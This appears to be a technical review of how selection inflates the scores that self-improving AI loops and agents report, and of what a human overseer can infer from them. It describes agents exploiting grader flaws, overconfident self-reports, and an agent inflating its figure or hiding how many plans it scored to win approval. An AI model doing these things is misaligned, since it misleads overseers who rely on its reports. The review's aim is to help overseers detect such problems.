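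All 112 updates in the earlier data were beneficial. A test that combined old and new questions approved 99 of them, while a test with the same budget that used only new questions approved 86. In two later experiments that mixed good and bad updates, the two tests led to nearly the same accuracy. Most of the good updates in those experiments were large enough for either test to detect.

The proof covers a single update and requires the developer to fix the training method before seeing any scores on the questions. A loop that writes four rewrites, picks the one that scores best on the same questions and repeats this 20 times meets neither condition. Selection inflates both the winning rewrite's score and the current version's, so the measured gain can still be too high, as it usually was in Hu and Tang's runs.

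### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Since most rewrites are harmful, a loop might do better if it required stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with three such rules. The first accepts the best rewrite only if its advantage is statistically significant at the 5% level. The second chooses a rewrite on half of the questions and confirms it on the other half. The third accepts a rewrite if it scored higher than the incumbent and its posterior mean gain, calculated using a prior from a pilot study, is positive.

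The table shows the results with 16 questions. The first column comes from an exploratory test of isolated decisions, each on newly drawn questions. The other columns are averages over the four combinations of model and task in the main study.

| Acceptance rule | Average real effect of one isolated decision | Average real gain over a whole run | Average excess of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
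| Keep-if-better | −0.47 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Significance test | 0.06 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Choose, then confirm | 0.06 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Posterior mean | 0.28 | 5.0 | 15.9 |

The stricter rules all did better in isolated decisions, but none of them did over whole runs. The significance test inflated the score by far the least, but it also produced the smallest real gain. An inflated score therefore doesn't prove that the system ended up worse than it would have under a stricter rule.

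The significance test did badly because it accepted only three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for keep-if-better. To pass with 16 questions, a rewrite must correct at least five of the incumbent's mistakes without adding new ones. On TREC, the 7B model's first rewrites scored about 5 points higher than the original on average, which is less than one extra correct answer in 16. The test therefore rejected most of the early improvements that produced the other rules' gains.

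It's less clear why the posterior-mean rule didn't help. In isolated decisions, it had avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer changes, and 59% of those it accepted were still harmful. Over a whole run, lock-in may already make keep-if-better accept fewer changes, leaving fewer losses for a stricter rule to prevent. The posterior-mean rule also accounts for only the current decision and depends on a prior that may be wrong. It did significantly worse than keep-if-better only on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run. Across all 32 pairs of runs, it ended 2.1 points lower than keep-if-better, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

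ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, reports better results for a strict acceptance rule. PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and skipping questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. The stake grows by half when only the new version is right and falls by half when only the incumbent is right. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. The chance of accepting a given useless change is at most 5%, the same guarantee as a Bayes factor of 20 gives.

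ZayxShawn planted a harmful sentence in the instructions of two small Qwen2.5 models, so that removing it would bring a large improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. The PACE rule accepted only the removal of the planted sentence. For the 1.5B model, final accuracy was the same under both rules. For the 3B model, average accuracy was higher under PACE, but the difference was within the variation between five runs.

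In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Keep-if-better made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while PACE made almost no changes. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but it didn't recur in the main study.

The two studies are compatible. A strict rule gives up little gain when the only real improvement is huge or when there is none, the cases PACE's main experiments covered. With a milder planted sentence, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs with the 1.5B model on TREC, a version of the betting test accepted no changes with 16 questions, while keep-if-better gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the betting test gained 16.0 points and keep-if-better gained 17.8.

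With thousands of test items, a loop can avoid accepting false improvements without giving up much real improvement. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model spend 200 rounds modifying a program that classified types of forest, using 2,000 test items. Under keep-if-better, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Under their own rule, REUSE, the model learns only whether a change was accepted, not how it scored, and acceptance requires more evidence as the rounds go on. REUSE accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, and its final gain was 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for keep-if-better. A cruder correction for the number of comparisons also avoided false improvements but gained only 2.35 points.

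A developer can also leave the threshold at zero and lower the noise. The agent system in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) attempts every selection task eight times, which reduces the standard deviation of a measured difference to 1.2 points. A change that really adds 1 point then passes 81% of the time, and one that loses 1.5 points passes 10%.

### Retraining and longer tasks

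Hu and Tang tested only changes to instructions, on tasks with short answers, using models with up to 27 billion parameters. Other researchers have studied systems that retrain themselves or work through long tasks.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. As a control, they put an untrained copy through the same evaluations. When they tested this copy twice, with one answer per problem each time, it seemed to have learned 6 of 200 problems and forgotten 9, although it had not changed.

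Researchers sometimes count the problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, an untrained copy of a model "learned" 7 of 25 competition problems. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 7 in the first evaluation, then solved each exactly once in 128 attempts in the second. The apparent improvement came from selecting the problems with the lowest first scores.

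Xu and colleagues then compared each trained model with eleven pooled evaluations of the untrained model. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved, while self-training improved results on at most 2. One self-trained model gained 5.6 points of average accuracy on a larger set of 1,163 problems but no longer reliably solved 106 of them, when noise alone would have accounted for about 8 such losses.

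Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied agents that use tools over many steps, including on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line. They had a language model write 100 sets of advice for such an agent. After allowing for luck, they found that choosing the best advice for each task would have raised the success rate by about 3 points, so some of the advice was useful. But in a similar pool, the usual methods for choosing between two sets of advice picked the better one only 45% to 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The difficulty Hu and Tang found with 16 questions is therefore at least as serious in these longer tasks, where the agent's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next.

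Some self-improving agents have gained 10 to 40 points on other benchmarks, far too much to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest of these gains and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the improvement. The sentence usually exploited a flaw in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing on held-out questions can't reveal this error if the same faulty grader marks them, and neither shrinkage nor a larger selection set would remove it.

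## What can a human overseer conclude from the value an agent reports?

An agent choosing among the ten plans in the earlier batch needs only the order of their scores, so it is right to choose the plan that scored 84 even if it never corrects the score. But the overseer who decides whether the plan goes ahead relies on the size of the score, and the plan's posterior mean is only 56.8. If the agent reports 84, an overseer who approves anything worth more than 60 will approve the plan by mistake, and one who pays up to the reported value will pay too much. The overseer may also prefer the plan to one from another department that careful measurement has shown to be worth 70, or relax the usual checks because the plan seems to be worth much more than it needs to be.

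This can happen even when the agent truthfully reports that the plan scored 84. The overseer's mistake is to read the score as if the agent had picked the plan before scoring it.

### Intervals and comparisons

Reports often give a 95% interval, which runs from 1.96 standard deviations of the noise below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For a plan picked in advance, this interval contains the true value 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent scores $N$ equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors and puts the interval around the highest score. The interval then contains the true value only if the largest error is between −1.96 and 1.96 standard deviations, which has probability

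$$0.975^N - 0.025^N .$$

| Plans scored | Average overestimate (noise standard deviations) | Chance that the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 47% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |

When the agent chooses between two plans, the 95% interval around its reported value still contains the true value 95% of the time, but nearly all the misses are now overestimates. This matters if the overseer waives a safety check whenever the whole interval lies above some safe level. If every plan's true value is exactly at that level, the overseer expects to waive the check wrongly 2.5% of the time, but does so 22% of the time when the agent has scored ten plans and 92% when it has scored 100.

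Ordinary intervals can be much more reliable in practice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* compares 167 experiments at Meta with their repeats. The 90% intervals around the uncorrected estimates had 92% coverage, although shrinkage still made the estimates more accurate.

An agent with a good prior can also report a better interval. The usual interval around the score of 84 runs from 45 to 123. The interval based on the posterior distribution runs from 39 to 74, which is less than half as wide, and it remains valid after selection. Statisticians have developed other corrected intervals, including those based on conditional inference and on the adaptive empirical likelihood method that Berman and colleagues propose.

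Comparing reports from two agents can also mislead an overseer if one agent scored more plans than the other. Suppose agent A scores three plans, agent B scores 100, and each reports its highest score. If all the plans are equally good and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 20 points, A's report is too high by an average of 17 points and B's by 50. B's plan therefore looks 33 points better on average. B's report is higher 97% of the time, because all 103 scores are equally likely to be the highest and 100 of them are B's.

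If the plans differ in value as much as those in the batch of ten, the reports average 69 for A and 106 for B, while the true values of the chosen plans average 54 and 61. B's longer search did find a better plan, but the average advantage is 7 points, compared with 37 in the reports.

### Why a flat discount fails

An overseer who knows that reports tend to be inflated might cut every reported value by, say, a third. The table shows how much a score of 84 should fall in different circumstances. Unless stated otherwise, the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20.

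| Where the score of 84 came from | Expected true value | Right discount |
|---|---|---|
| Careful scoring, with a noise standard deviation of 5 | 77 | 8% |
| Ordinary scoring | 57 | 32% |
| An experimental plan, of a kind that averages 30 | 41 | 51% |
| The highest of ten scores for the same plan | 52 | 38% |
| The best of 3 equally good plans, with no prior for their value | 67 | 20% |
| The best of 100 equally good plans, with no prior for their value | 34 | 60% |

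The number of candidates doesn't affect the first three rows, because shrinkage already accounts for it. It matters in the last two because the overseer has no other way to tell how much of the score is luck. It also matters when an agent scores one plan repeatedly and reports only the best result. The Meta paper likewise warns that even an analyst with a good prior needs an extra correction when a company tests a single change many times and uses only the successful tests.

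Corrections for overestimation can vary widely, as they did at Amazon. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler added up the measured effects of the features that met the launch criteria in the company's 2023 A/B tests. Replacing each effect with its posterior mean lowered the total by nearly 60%. The reductions for the twelve product groups ranged from about 42% to 80%. Two groups each appeared to contribute 3.6% of the original total, but their corrected contributions were 1.0% and 1.9%. Cutting every group's figure by 60% would therefore get the total about right but give some groups too much credit and others too little.

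The discount can also depend on the size of the effect. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, split the visitors in each of 1,026 experiments into two halves, selected the 168 experiments whose effects looked significant in one half, and used the other half to measure how inflated those effects were. The inflation was worse in smaller experiments, and the largest effects needed proportionally little correction, as they would under a fat-tailed prior. A flat discount would therefore shrink the largest effects too much.

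An overseer who wants only the total for a group of launched features can use a simpler correction. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied such totals, and *MUSE* (2025) summarises their finding that adding up only the significant experiments can inflate a company's overall impact. If a test has a true effect $\mu$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a launch threshold $K$, it adds an average error of

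$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{K-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

to the total, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Suppose a company tests 100 useless features and launches those that score above 1.96 standard deviations. It launches 2.5 on average and claims a total gain of 5.8 standard deviations, all of it error. Deng and colleagues point out that Lee and Shen's correction applies to the total and not to each feature, because it averages over tests that pass and tests that fail. The overseer therefore also needs to know about the tests that failed.

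### What a report should disclose

| What the agent discloses | What the overseer can compute |
|---|---|
| How many plans it scored, including those it dropped early | The largest average overestimate that independent noise could cause |
| The noise in the winning score | The posterior mean, given a prior |
| The scores of all the plans | Whether this batch looks unusual, and how close the runner-up came |
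| Which errors the plans share | How much of the noise affected the choice, and how much may have raised every score |
| How often it scored the winner, and which results it used | Whether the score is an average or a lucky maximum |
| The default's estimate and its noise | The expected gain over the default |
| Earlier reports and how those plans turned out | A prior, and a check on the agent's forecasts |
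| Whether it has already shrunk the figure | Whether to apply a correction or leave the figure alone |
| A new score for the chosen plan | An estimate free of selection |

An overseer can check the reported value against a new score, from data not used to choose the option, without needing a prior or a count of the candidates. Hu and Tang used held-out scores of this kind to find that small selection sets overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points. The agent must report the new score whatever it turns out to be. If it rescores its five best plans and reports whichever does best, it is selecting again, which can inflate the new score too.

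Earlier results matter because one batch of scores reveals little about the prior. In principle, the overseer can estimate the prior variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. For ten plans like those in the batch, this gives 500 − 400 = 100 on average, but the variance of ten scores typically differs from its expected value by about 240. The overseer therefore can't tell from one batch whether the plans differ in true value at all. Pooling fifty such batches would reduce the typical error to about 33.

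The prior doesn't have to be exact. In Kessler's simulations, posterior means were less biased than raw totals as long as the company's assumed standard deviation for the true effects was at least half the real one.

### Reports on tuned language models

Developers often search for the instructions or examples that make a language model score best, then report the winner's score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, did this with eleven models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four computing budgets. They then scored every shortlisted version on a separate set of questions. The highest of these scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Estimates from their own method stayed within about 0.2 points of it.

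Part of that gap is the winner's real advantage over the rest of the shortlist, not overestimation. The reference value averages the whole shortlist, giving only slightly more weight to better versions. A version that scores 10 points higher than another gets 11% more weight. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks the winner on half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages the results over ten random splits. The highest scores exceeded the resulting averages by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

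Even a small overestimate can change a decision. One Mistral model scored 16.9% on the mathematics questions with its default instructions. The best version from one search scored 17.4%, which seemed to justify replacing the default. When Zhang and colleagues picked winners on one set of questions and scored them on another, the figure was 16.3%, lower than the default's score.

### Large reported gains from policies that achieve nothing

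An overseer can miss an overestimate even with separate data if they rely on a model to predict what would have happened. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common procedure of this kind. An organisation has records of each person's treatment and outcome. It fits a model to these records, uses the model to choose better treatments and then uses a model again to predict how much people will gain.

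To see how common this is, researchers searched for papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. A language model narrowed the 875 results to 111, which the researchers read in full. They kept 55 that had estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of the 55, 53 used a model to evaluate the improvement, and 35 used exactly the same model that had chosen the decision. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval, and none of the intervals accounted for the effect of the optimisation.

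Many of the papers cite the model's accuracy (25 papers) or the stability of its results (19) to support their estimates. Four used a second model trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that all of these precautions together can still fail, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

In one example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to a peak and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the peak benefit is 100, at 98% of the maximum dose. A straight line fits nearly all the data well, with a typical error of about 8. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the model's error is largest. The model predicts a benefit of 99 there, but the true benefit is zero. This error is systematic and doesn't come from noise in the data, so a second model fitted to new data would give the same line and the same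 prediction, and averaging more data doesn't help.

The team then tested the procedure on a realistic problem, assigning refugees to American cities where they are likely to find work. Two earlier proposals had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. The researchers simulated refugees and 43 cities that resembled the real ones, but made each person's chance of finding work the average of two numbers, one that depended only on the person and one that depended only on the city. When every city is full, moving someone to a better city takes a place from another person who would have benefited just as much, so no assignment can raise the expected employment rate.

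They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and assigned 1,000 new ones, repeating the evaluation 250 times. The method from one of the earlier proposals estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the largest false gain without eliminating it, and didn't help at all for one of the other types.

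An alternative called *inverse probability weighting* doesn't use predictions. It counts only the refugees who had already gone to the city the program would choose for them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The resulting estimate is right on average but is based on few people. If all 43 cities were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would count. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a precise estimate that is wrong and an unbiased one that is too imprecise to reveal the error. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that evaluating programs with predictions can produce large apparent gains when there are none, but they stress that it doesn't prove the published programs ineffective.

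### Confidence in an agent's own answers

An agent may report how likely it is to have succeeded instead of a value, but selection can inflate this figure too. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) describes a method where a language model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest certainty, calculated from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) reviews other methods of this type. Suppose ten answers to a question each have a 60% chance of being right, and the model's confidence in them also averages 60%, with random variation of 10 points. The highest confidence averages 75%, but that answer is still only 60% likely to be right. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that picking the best of several answers can make confidence less reliable even when the selection scores contain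 no noise.

Language-model agents are often overconfident, but much of this can't come from selecting among finished answers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident throughout, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models overestimated their success on command-line tasks by 13 to 41 percentage points before taking any action, when they had no finished work to choose from.

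In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models forecast almost complete success at the start of simulated physical tasks. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but at the end they still overestimated how much they had completed. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that every model that failed at its robot tasks sometimes judged that it had succeeded, and one did so in every trial.

These figures don't show what caused the overconfidence. Training may have rewarded confident language, the agent may have missed evidence of failure, or it may have considered several approaches and judged its chances by the one that looked most promising. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates by telling the model to look for bugs in the work, but this doesn't identify the cause, because a prompt that lowers estimates would offset overconfidence from any source.

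An overseer could measure how much of the overestimate comes from selection by recording the agent's confidence in every answer, including those it rejects. Suppose all the answers average 75% confidence and 60% are right, while the ones the agent selects average 90% confidence and 65% are right. Confidence is 15 points too high across all answers and 25 points too high across the selected ones, so selection adds 10 points.

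To test for motivated reporting, where an agent inflates its figure to win approval, the overseer can keep the answers and the evidence the same and change only what depends on the report. If the agent gives a higher figure when approval depends on it, selection can't explain the difference. An agent with this motive could also exploit selection without stating a false number, by searching longer and not disclosing how many plans it scored.

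### When overseers distrust too much

An overseer disappointed by several reports may start to reject good proposals. Suppose the overseer cuts every score by a third and approves a plan only if the result is above 60. A carefully measured plan with a score of 70 and a noise standard deviation of 5 has a posterior mean of 66, so the overseer should approve it. But the flat cut lowers its score to 47, so the overseer rejects it, and agents gain nothing by measuring carefully.

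Judging agents by how far their plans fall short of the reported value has a similar drawback. When the plans differed in value, agent B's report was too high by 45 points on average and agent A's by only 15. An overseer who therefore trusted A more and always took A's plan would lose 7 points on average.

The refugee programs are a real case in which an overseer could have distrusted the reported gains too much. After Bastani's team privately shared its criticism, the researchers behind one of the programs re-evaluated it with methods that correct for the model's errors (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*). They used the original data, in which 33.7% of the refugees had found work. The original method had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and three other methods gave 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2. The researchers suggest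 that their models may have kept predictions close to the average, as shrinkage does, and so underestimated the real differences between cities.

This is good evidence that selection doesn't explain the program's whole apparent gain, but the size of the gain remains uncertain. Two of the three 95% intervals included zero, and the third, the narrowest, ran from 1.1 to 20.6 points. In newer data, the original method estimated a gain of 8.4 points, while inverse probability weighting alone estimated 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Still, an overseer who dismissed the program because its evaluation was flawed would probably have rejected a useful program.

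An overseer who insists on proof may also reject small but real improvements. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large tests of website changes for which others had claimed big gains. The median test had 2.4 million users, yet the tests couldn't measure effects on revenue per user or purchase rates precisely enough within a practical time. If a plan is easy to reverse, the overseer can approve it on a positive posterior mean without waiting for proof.
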